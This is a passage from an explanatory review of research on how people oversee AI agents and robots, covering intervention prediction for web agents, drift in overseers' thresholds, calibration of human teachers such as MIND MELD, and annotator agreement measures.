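Guo and colleagues next trained language models to predict at each step whether the user was about to intervene. The models received the screenshot, the page structure, the steps so far and the agent's proposed action. The researchers left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. The test data had 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

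| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions predicted | Predicted correctly, out of 37 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Always predicts one | 14.7% | 251 | 37 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained on these data | 23.9% | about 220 | 34 | 0.187 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained on these data | 68.1% | 67 | 12 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on these data | 85.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.303 |

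The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. For Gemma, accuracy rose 61.4 percentage points, from 23.9% to 85.3%. But the untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step, and a rule that never predicts one also gets 85.3%. Training did make Gemma's predictions more selective. The trained model predicted 16 interventions and was right about 8, but it missed the other 29 of the 37 actual interventions.

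The timing score rewards a prediction at exactly the right step and penalises earlier false ones by the square of their distance d from the real intervention:

score = s(c − 0.2 × Σd²) / s(1)

Here s is the logistic function, and c is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise. By this formula, a model that never predicts an intervention would score 0.68, but its published score is 0, so the scoring apparently includes a rule missing from the formula. On this score, the trained Gemma barely beat Claude 4 Sonnet, which had seen none of the data.

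To test whether style matters, the researchers took a smaller general model, LLaVA 8B, which scored 0.201 on all the users together, and trained it further on each group separately. The CowCorpus model card gives the resulting timing scores:

| Model trained further on | Score on collaborative users | Score on hands-on users | Score on takeover users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative users | 0.187 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
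| Hands-on users | 0.130 | 0.583 | 0.027 |
| Takeover users | 0.058 | 0.468 | 0.009 |

The table follows the paper, in which each group's own model did best, except that the hands-on model did best for takeover users. The model card swaps the labels for the models and the users they were tested on, but that would make the hands-on model best for every group.

For collaborative and hands-on users, the matching model clearly outscored the other two. But scores differed much more between groups of users than between models. The worst model for hands-on users scored 0.417, while the best model for collaborative users scored 0.187. People who step in often are easier to predict. No model could predict takeover users, whose data contained only 11 steps with interventions. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who rarely intervene could benefit from a model trained on people who often do, but scores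 of 0.027 and 0.009 are so close to zero that they hardly support this.

The most useful comparison would test each group's own model and the general model on the same users, but the published scores for the general model cover all users together. As a rough estimate, the average of the three group models' scores on their own groups, weighted by the number of steps in each group's data (793, 296 and 131), is about 0.26, against 0.20 for the general model. This favours separate models, but the two figures may not cover the same test data, and with only 37 interventions in the main test, a few lucky predictions could produce the gap.

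### The trial with live users

Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a browser agent, PlowPilot, which prompts the user to step in only when it predicts that the user would want to. They invited the original 20 participants back, and the four who came each received the model for their group. Twelve new people followed the same procedure. Across six questions, the 16 participants rated PlowPilot 36.8% better on average than the original 20 had rated the earlier agent. For example, the average rating for whether the agent made them faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

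The researchers attribute the whole improvement to predicting interventions, because the underlying agent had not changed. But PlowPilot also asked for attention less often, and users might have liked that just as much if its requests had come at random moments. Nobody in the trial used the general model, so we can't tell from the ratings whether fitting people's styles helped. The comparison is also mostly between different people, since only four took part in both rounds. The researchers found no significant difference between new and returning participants on at least four of the six questions, but with only four returning participants, the test would have detected only large differences.

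### When habits change

Both studies assume stable habits. The robot supervisors went through all three phases in one experiment, and the web users' tasks typically took an hour to an hour and a half, so neither study shows whether a fitted model would still be accurate a month later. The four returning web users could have provided some evidence, but Guo and colleagues report only those users' ratings, not whether their styles had changed.

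A developer could let each threshold move gradually and refit it as new interventions arrive. But this effectively treats the same person in January and June as two overseers, so, as with the code reviewers, a fall in interventions could come from a better agent or a higher threshold. To tell which, the developer would have to include some of January's recordings in that person's June work.

With robots, the risk can still be calculated from physics, so drift should show up directly as a change in the average V at interventions. However, some of this evidence is lost when a robot has adapted to its supervisor. If the robot always turns at the supervisor's old threshold, a supervisor who has become stricter will step in before the turn, and the developer will notice, but one who has become more lenient will have no reason to step in. Even when the robot fails to see an obstacle, the supervisor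 may step in as soon as it misses its usual turning point, so the intervention reflects the robot's rule more than the supervisor's own threshold. A model refitted on such data could easily become more cautious, but could become less cautious only with difficulty.

The problem with the gates for robot arms also arises for web agents if PlowPilot's users learn to wait for its requests. A hands-on user may also become hands-off after coming to trust a better agent, and PlowPilot would keep interrupting them based on the old label.

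### New overseers

A new overseer has no history to fit. The usual statistical remedy is to start from the average of other people and give the newcomer's own data more weight as they accumulate:

estimated threshold = k × own average + (1 − k) × group average, where k = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of the newcomer's interventions, σ is the noise within one person, and τ is the spread of thresholds between people. If the noise is twice the spread, σ²/τ² is 4. After four interventions, the newcomer's own average and the group's average have equal weight. After 40, the average number in the robot study, the newcomer's average has a weight of 91%.

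Forty interventions are easy to collect in a simulator where every run heads for an obstacle. Web users took only one or two steps themselves in a typical task, so collecting as many from one user could take dozens of tasks. If someone never steps in, there are no interventions to average, and the developer can infer only that the person's threshold is probably higher than the risks they have let pass. Until a newcomer has enough interventions on record, the formula treats them as roughly average even if they are unusually strict, which is a mistake if the developer hired them for their caution.

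Groups such as those in CowCorpus could shorten the wait, because the developer would only have to estimate the newcomer's style. But that requires a reliable way to assign people to a style early on, and no such method was tested on these data. The researchers split the records into training and test sets by task, not by user, so the prediction results don't show how well the models work for new users. The paper also doesn't explain how they chose a model for the 12 new people in the trial.

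### Whose threshold the agent should obey

A model fitted to the two warehouse overseers would give thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, which are much better than the misleading pooled limit, but the developer still wouldn't know which threshold the robot should respect. Welinder and colleagues could treat thresholds as errors to correct because a photograph either contains a duck or it doesn't, but no such fact can settle a disagreement between two overseers who weigh broken stock against delays differently.

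Following each supervisor's own threshold was reasonable for the simulated vehicles, because a vehicle that had detected an obstacle could avoid it under the standard rule anyway. The extra caution only kept the supervisor from worrying. A web agent that books somebody's flight can also reasonably follow that person's habits. But an agent fitted to a hands-off user would almost never ask for confirmation, even before making a large payment or sending a message to the wrong person. For actions that are hard to undo or that affect others, a developer would need to set a minimum level of checking, whatever the user's style.

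Even where one supervisor clearly has authority, the fitted threshold may not reflect what that person wants. The robot model separates a supervisor's belief about turning from the margin they want, so in principle it could identify someone who steps in early only because they underestimate how sharply the robot turns. The developer should then show that person how sharply it turns instead of making the robot more cautious. In practice, belief and preference are hard to tell apart. McPherson and colleagues interpret the five sets with gradual early turns as a preference for such turns, but their method produced those shapes by adjusting the robot's supposed turning rate. The same fit could describe five people who like gentle turns or five people who are wrong about how the robot turns, and the developer would have to ask them which it was.

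## Calibrating human teachers with tasks whose answers are known

A fitted overseer model can show that one supervisor is stricter than another, but not how far either is from a standard. Calibration tasks supply that standard by having every supervisor judge the same prepared situations, each with a known reference answer. A developer can use the gap between a supervisor's answers and the reference answers to correct that supervisor's later labels or to train the supervisor.

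### Learning each person's steering errors

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, tried the idea on people teaching a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. The study used DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and a person labels every moment with the action the learner should have taken. Each participant watched the same twelve recorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show where the car should go, but the car on the screen did not respond.

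A path planner supplied the reference answers. At each point of a recording, it calculated the best route to the ball, and a controller converted the route into a wheel angle. The error in a label is the person's angle minus the planner's angle. If the person turns the wheel to 60 degrees and the planner's angle is 40 degrees, the error is 20 degrees.

The system, MIND MELD, learns to predict these errors in three steps:

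1. A network reads a short stretch of the person's steering and condenses it into a summary. It needs a stretch because a single wheel angle cannot show whether somebody is late.
2. Another network combines the summary with a personal code, a short list of numbers that belongs to that participant, and predicts the error.
3. A further network tries to recover the personal code from the summary and the predicted error. This pushes the code to carry real information about how the person steers.

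Training adjusts the networks and the codes together to minimise

(recovered code − personal code)² + (predicted error − actual error)²

On a new drive, where the planner has supplied no answer, MIND MELD subtracts the predicted error from the person's label. If someone turns the wheel to 50 degrees and the predicted error is 15 degrees, the car trains on 35 degrees.

Schrum and colleagues first tested MIND MELD on simulated drivers who turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and who were early, late or on time. It improved their labels by 61% on the calibration drives and by 55% on drives it had not seen. This was an easy test, since the simulated drivers had the kinds of fault the system was built to find. With 34 real people, the labels improved by 63% on a drive held out of training. The same people had supplied the training data, so this result doesn't show how well the system would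 work for someone new. The personal codes correlated strongly with how far people over- or under-steered (−0.69) and with how late or early they were (0.70), but not significantly with personality or driving experience.

### From better labels to a better driver

The follow-up, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), tested new people and examined whether the car learned more from the corrected labels. It replaced the twelve drives with sixteen, four of them for practice. The old drives had few obstacles and the car never reached the ball, so they could not be used to learn how people respond to a car that is doing well. The researchers trained the networks on 76 people, then froze them and recruited 42 others. For each newcomer, they started from the average code and adjusted only that code to fit the person's steering on the calibration drives. Labels improved by 55% for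 the original group and by 37.6% for the newcomers.

Each newcomer then taught the car a harder course by several methods. With corrected labels, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger, and its average final distance from the ball fell from 24.8 to 20.4. People whose steering lagged more tended to gain more from the correction, with a moderate correlation of 0.36.

Only part of this gain appears to be personal. *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) reports a further test in which the researchers corrected people's labels with a randomly chosen stranger's code and retrained the car. The average distance was 22.2, significantly worse than with the right code but still better than DAgger's 24.8. Roughly 60% of the gain remained (2.6 out of 4.4), probably because many people share the same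 faults and a general correction removes them. Similarly, for the supervisors of simulated vehicles, one cautious rule for everybody worked at least as well as rules fitted to each person.

Schrum also deliberately shifted the planner's answers away from the optimum. MIND MELD still beat DAgger when the shift was 15%, but its advantage shrank as the shift grew. Slightly wrong reference answers are therefore tolerable, at least for steering.

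None of this concerns an intervention threshold, because participants steered throughout and never decided whether to step in. "Late" means that their steering lagged behind the planner's. Schrum and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning as concerned with *when* people give feedback and their own method as concerned with *how*, and they suggest combining them.

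### Shared recordings for intervention thresholds

A similar design could measure thresholds. In a hypothetical version, a developer lets the warehouse robot complete many simulated runs with nobody there to stop it, and picks 100 of them at random. For each moment of each run, the developer simulates the rest of the run many times with small changes and counts the collisions to estimate the risk at that moment. Overseers then watch the recordings and mark the point at which they would stop the robot, or let the run finish.

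Averaging the risk at the points a person marks gives an estimate of their intervention threshold on an absolute scale, though the estimate is slightly too high if they react slowly.

In June, the same recordings come back. Suppose the robot has had several updates since January, and two overseers, Ana and Ben, produce these figures:

| Overseer and month | Average risk at the marks | January recordings stopped | Live runs stopped |
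|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, January | 0.30 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Ana, June | 0.30 | 20 of 100 | 10% |
| Ben, January | 0.30 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Ben, June | 0.45 | 10 of 100 | 5% |

Ana's marks have not moved, so the better robot explains why she stops half as many live runs. Ben's live stops have fallen by three-quarters, from 20% to 5%. He now stops only half as many of the January recordings, so his live rate would have dropped to about 10% even with the January robot. The further drop to 5% comes from the better robot and matches the halving in Ana's live stops. If all ten changed verdicts go in the same direction, chance alone would produce that only about once in 500 times.

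Ben may be marking later because he assumes he is watching the June robot, which usually recovers, and so judges the same scene to be safer. To find out, the developer can ask him, at the moment he marks, how likely a collision is. If he answers 30% when the simulated risk is 45%, his threshold is still 30% and his belief about the robot has changed. If he answers 45%, he is accepting more risk than before. People are not very good at stating probabilities, but a large shift should still be noticeable.

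Overseers may also recognise a recording and repeat their old answer, so the developer could hold back part of the set for later months. If overseers learn the reference answers, the recordings start to train them, and a steady result in June may only show that the training worked. A developer who wants to both train and measure overseers needs one set for practice with feedback and another for measurement without it.

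### Adjusting the labels or the overseers

Suppose the warehouse has set a risk limit of 0.4. On the recordings, a strict overseer presses stop two seconds before the risk reaches the limit, and a lenient one presses it three seconds after. Following MIND MELD, the developer could shift the times of their live stops without trying to change when they press the button, moving the strict overseer's stops two seconds later and the lenient overseer's three seconds earlier.

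Correcting labels can make lenient data stricter more easily than it can make strict data more lenient. The log already contains the three seconds before a stop, so the developer only has to relabel them to move the stop earlier. Moving a stop later would require simulating the next two seconds or relying on runs that somebody else let continue, because the run ended where the strict overseer stopped it. Correcting labels also can't undo the robot's collision with the box while the lenient overseer was waiting.

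Schrum argues that when software silently corrects people's teaching mistakes, the robot does well, so they conclude that they teach well and carry the same habits to a robot without the correction. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) therefore used the personal codes to train the teachers. The system measures how far a person's code is from an ideal teacher's and turns the distance into a spoken instruction, such as to turn the wheel slightly less.

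The first of their three experiments had 27 participants, who repeated the calibration drives four times. One group heard helpful instructions, one heard instructions meant to make them worse, and one heard none. The helpful instructions moved people's codes 0.33 closer to the ideal, and the harmful ones 0.30 further away. The third group hardly changed (0.01), so practice without feedback evidently did little.

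The helpful instructions covered only how far to turn the wheel, and the people who received them got worse at timing. In the next experiment, with 39 people, instructions that covered both steering distance and timing improved both. An overseer who is told only that they stop the robot too often might similarly begin to miss real dangers, so training should track false alarms and misses together.

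The last experiment tested whether instructing the teachers helped the car. Sixty people taught it in three new environments, and half received instructions between rounds. By the third round, the car finished significantly closer to its goal when its teacher had received instructions (p = 0.045). When participants repeated the calibration drives at the end, the instructed group had improved significantly more than the other group in how far they turned the wheel, but not in timing.

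Feedback on judgments seems to work as well as feedback on movements. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to score a robot arm's movements with a slider. Half practised with a second on-screen bar showing the ideal score. Their scoring errors fell by 83% on the skill they had practised, reaching a point, and by 64% on one they had not, reaching a line. The other half practised without the bar and did not improve significantly. On the unpractised skill, the error in the arm's movements fell by 70% after guidance, but with so few people this was not statistically significant. The study is better evidence that people's improved judgment carries over to a new task than that the robot's movements improve as a result.

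The evidence is thinner for operators who steer robots remotely. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports a pilot in which automatic feedback after each attempt seemed to help novices make fewer errors. The pilot had three operators who all performed a handover task, but only one received feedback on it, so the difference in errors may be due to differences between the operators.

Forms of training other than feedback address different causes of inconsistency. Mitchell and colleagues propose teaching overseers which errors to expect from an AI system, which should improve sensitivity. They also suggest teaching people to notice when their attention is flagging and rotating them between tasks, which should reduce lapses. A written protocol like the one for robot arms states a threshold but cannot show people where it lies in practice. Recordings with feedback can show this, so they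 probably best suit overseers who detect problems equally well but stop the agent at different points.

### Measuring agreement before and after training

If overseers agree more often after training, the training has not necessarily made them more consistent. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two annotators judge 120 conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail requests. At first they agreed on whether the agent had complied with company policy in 65.0% of cases. After a meeting to align their criteria, they judged all 120 again and agreed on 74.2%. Yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, did not rise:

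kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement was 0.317 before the meeting and 0.306 after it. Back-calculation shows that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%. Two people who both answer "compliant" most of the time will often agree without looking closely, and in the second round each gave that answer in at least 69% of cases. The meeting also changed the rule to count an agent as compliant if it corrected its own mistake before the conversation ended. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from the new rule rather than closer judgment.

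Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Im chose both measures in advance because kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. This problem will always arise with overseers of a good robot, since they nearly always let it continue. A developer would learn more from the difference between the overseers' average marks on the recordings.

People can also come to agree with each other without coming closer to the reference. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), two annotators took a blind test of 30 text pairs before and after studying a guide and 90 worked examples. After the training they converged on a strict rule, but their agreement with the original reference labels was low. More than half the test pairs were borderline cases on which the strict rule and the more liberal original labels gave different answers. The paper concludes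 that calibration led the annotators to converge on the rule but did not settle whether the rule was right.

A developer therefore needs to measure both kinds of agreement. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a design that does this. Seven annotators code the same material before and after a workshop, and the researchers compare each annotator's codes with a standard set by three experts and with every other annotator's codes.

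One workshop may not be enough, though. Clinical researchers call it "rater drift" when clinicians gradually change how they score patients' symptoms, through habit or fatigue. In *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated psychiatric ratings, the human raters had to reach a reliability of 0.8 before data collection began and then recalibrated every week. The weekly sessions were a precaution, and the right interval for people overseeing robots could be quite different.

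All these annotators and clinicians judged conversations, texts or interviews, and none had to decide while an agent was moving. Their results may not apply fully to people who have a second or two to press a button.

### When tolerance for risk has no correct value

A planner can calculate the shortest route to an orange ball, but not how many broken boxes are acceptable to save an hour of packing time. When overseers disagree about that tradeoff, calibrating them would just replace their values with the developer's.

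Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MIND MELD, assumes a single best solution, whereas one passenger may want the fastest route and another the scenic one. Schrum's thesis treats differences in steering as errors to remove, but differences in how cautiously people want a self-driving car to behave as preferences to respect.

One reply is that a reference can be a decision instead of a fact. Drivers disagree about the right speed for a road but accept that somebody has to set a limit. A warehouse operator can decide that robots must stop at a risk of 0.4, and use the recordings to check that overseers apply that limit. The strict overseer only has to accept that the operator is entitled to choose 0.4, not that it is correct. This seems reasonable for a shared workplace, because the robot needs one limit, which would otherwise depend on who was on shift.

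The reply gives authority to the standard but does not make it a good one, and successful training is not evidence that it is. In the steering experiment, harmful instructions moved people about as far as helpful ones. Sun and colleagues took their ideal scores from a formula that penalises large movements, so a movement that reached the target could earn the lowest score. The novices learned to score that way too. Overseers would probably converge on a limit of 0.7 as readily as on 0.4. Whoever sets the limit needs separate reasons for it, and should hear from both the people who walk the aisles and the people who pay for the boxes.

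Before training overseers, a developer can try to separate errors from disagreements by asking them to estimate risk. Suppose the simulated risk at some moment is 20%. One overseer says 20% and stops the robot, another says 20% and waits, and a third says 5% and waits. The third has made an error, which the robot's record might correct. The other two disagree about how bad an accident would be compared with an unnecessary stop, and the operator has to choose between them. If the developer trained all three to stop, their logged decisions would match, and nobody could tell from the log that two of them had waited for different reasons. Schrum similarly suggests that robots that learn from demonstrations could ask people what they intended before deciding what to correct.

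Calibration can also train overseers to ignore risks that the reference answers leave out. If the simulator treats all collisions as equally harmful, an overseer who stops the robot earlier near glass will look inconsistent. Training would teach that person to wait as long near glass as near cardboard, and the developer would lose the only sign that the risk figures omit how much harm a collision does.

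Keeping the original judgments limits this loss. Im's annotators still disagreed about 62 of the 120 conversations after both rounds. They settled every dispute, though they were free not to, and the published data include both their original labels and the agreed ones. A warehouse could likewise train its robot on the official limit and keep each overseer's uncorrected marks. If the warehouse later begins to stock glass, or a new manager wants a different limit, the developer can check those marks to see which overseers had been stopping the robot earlier, and where.
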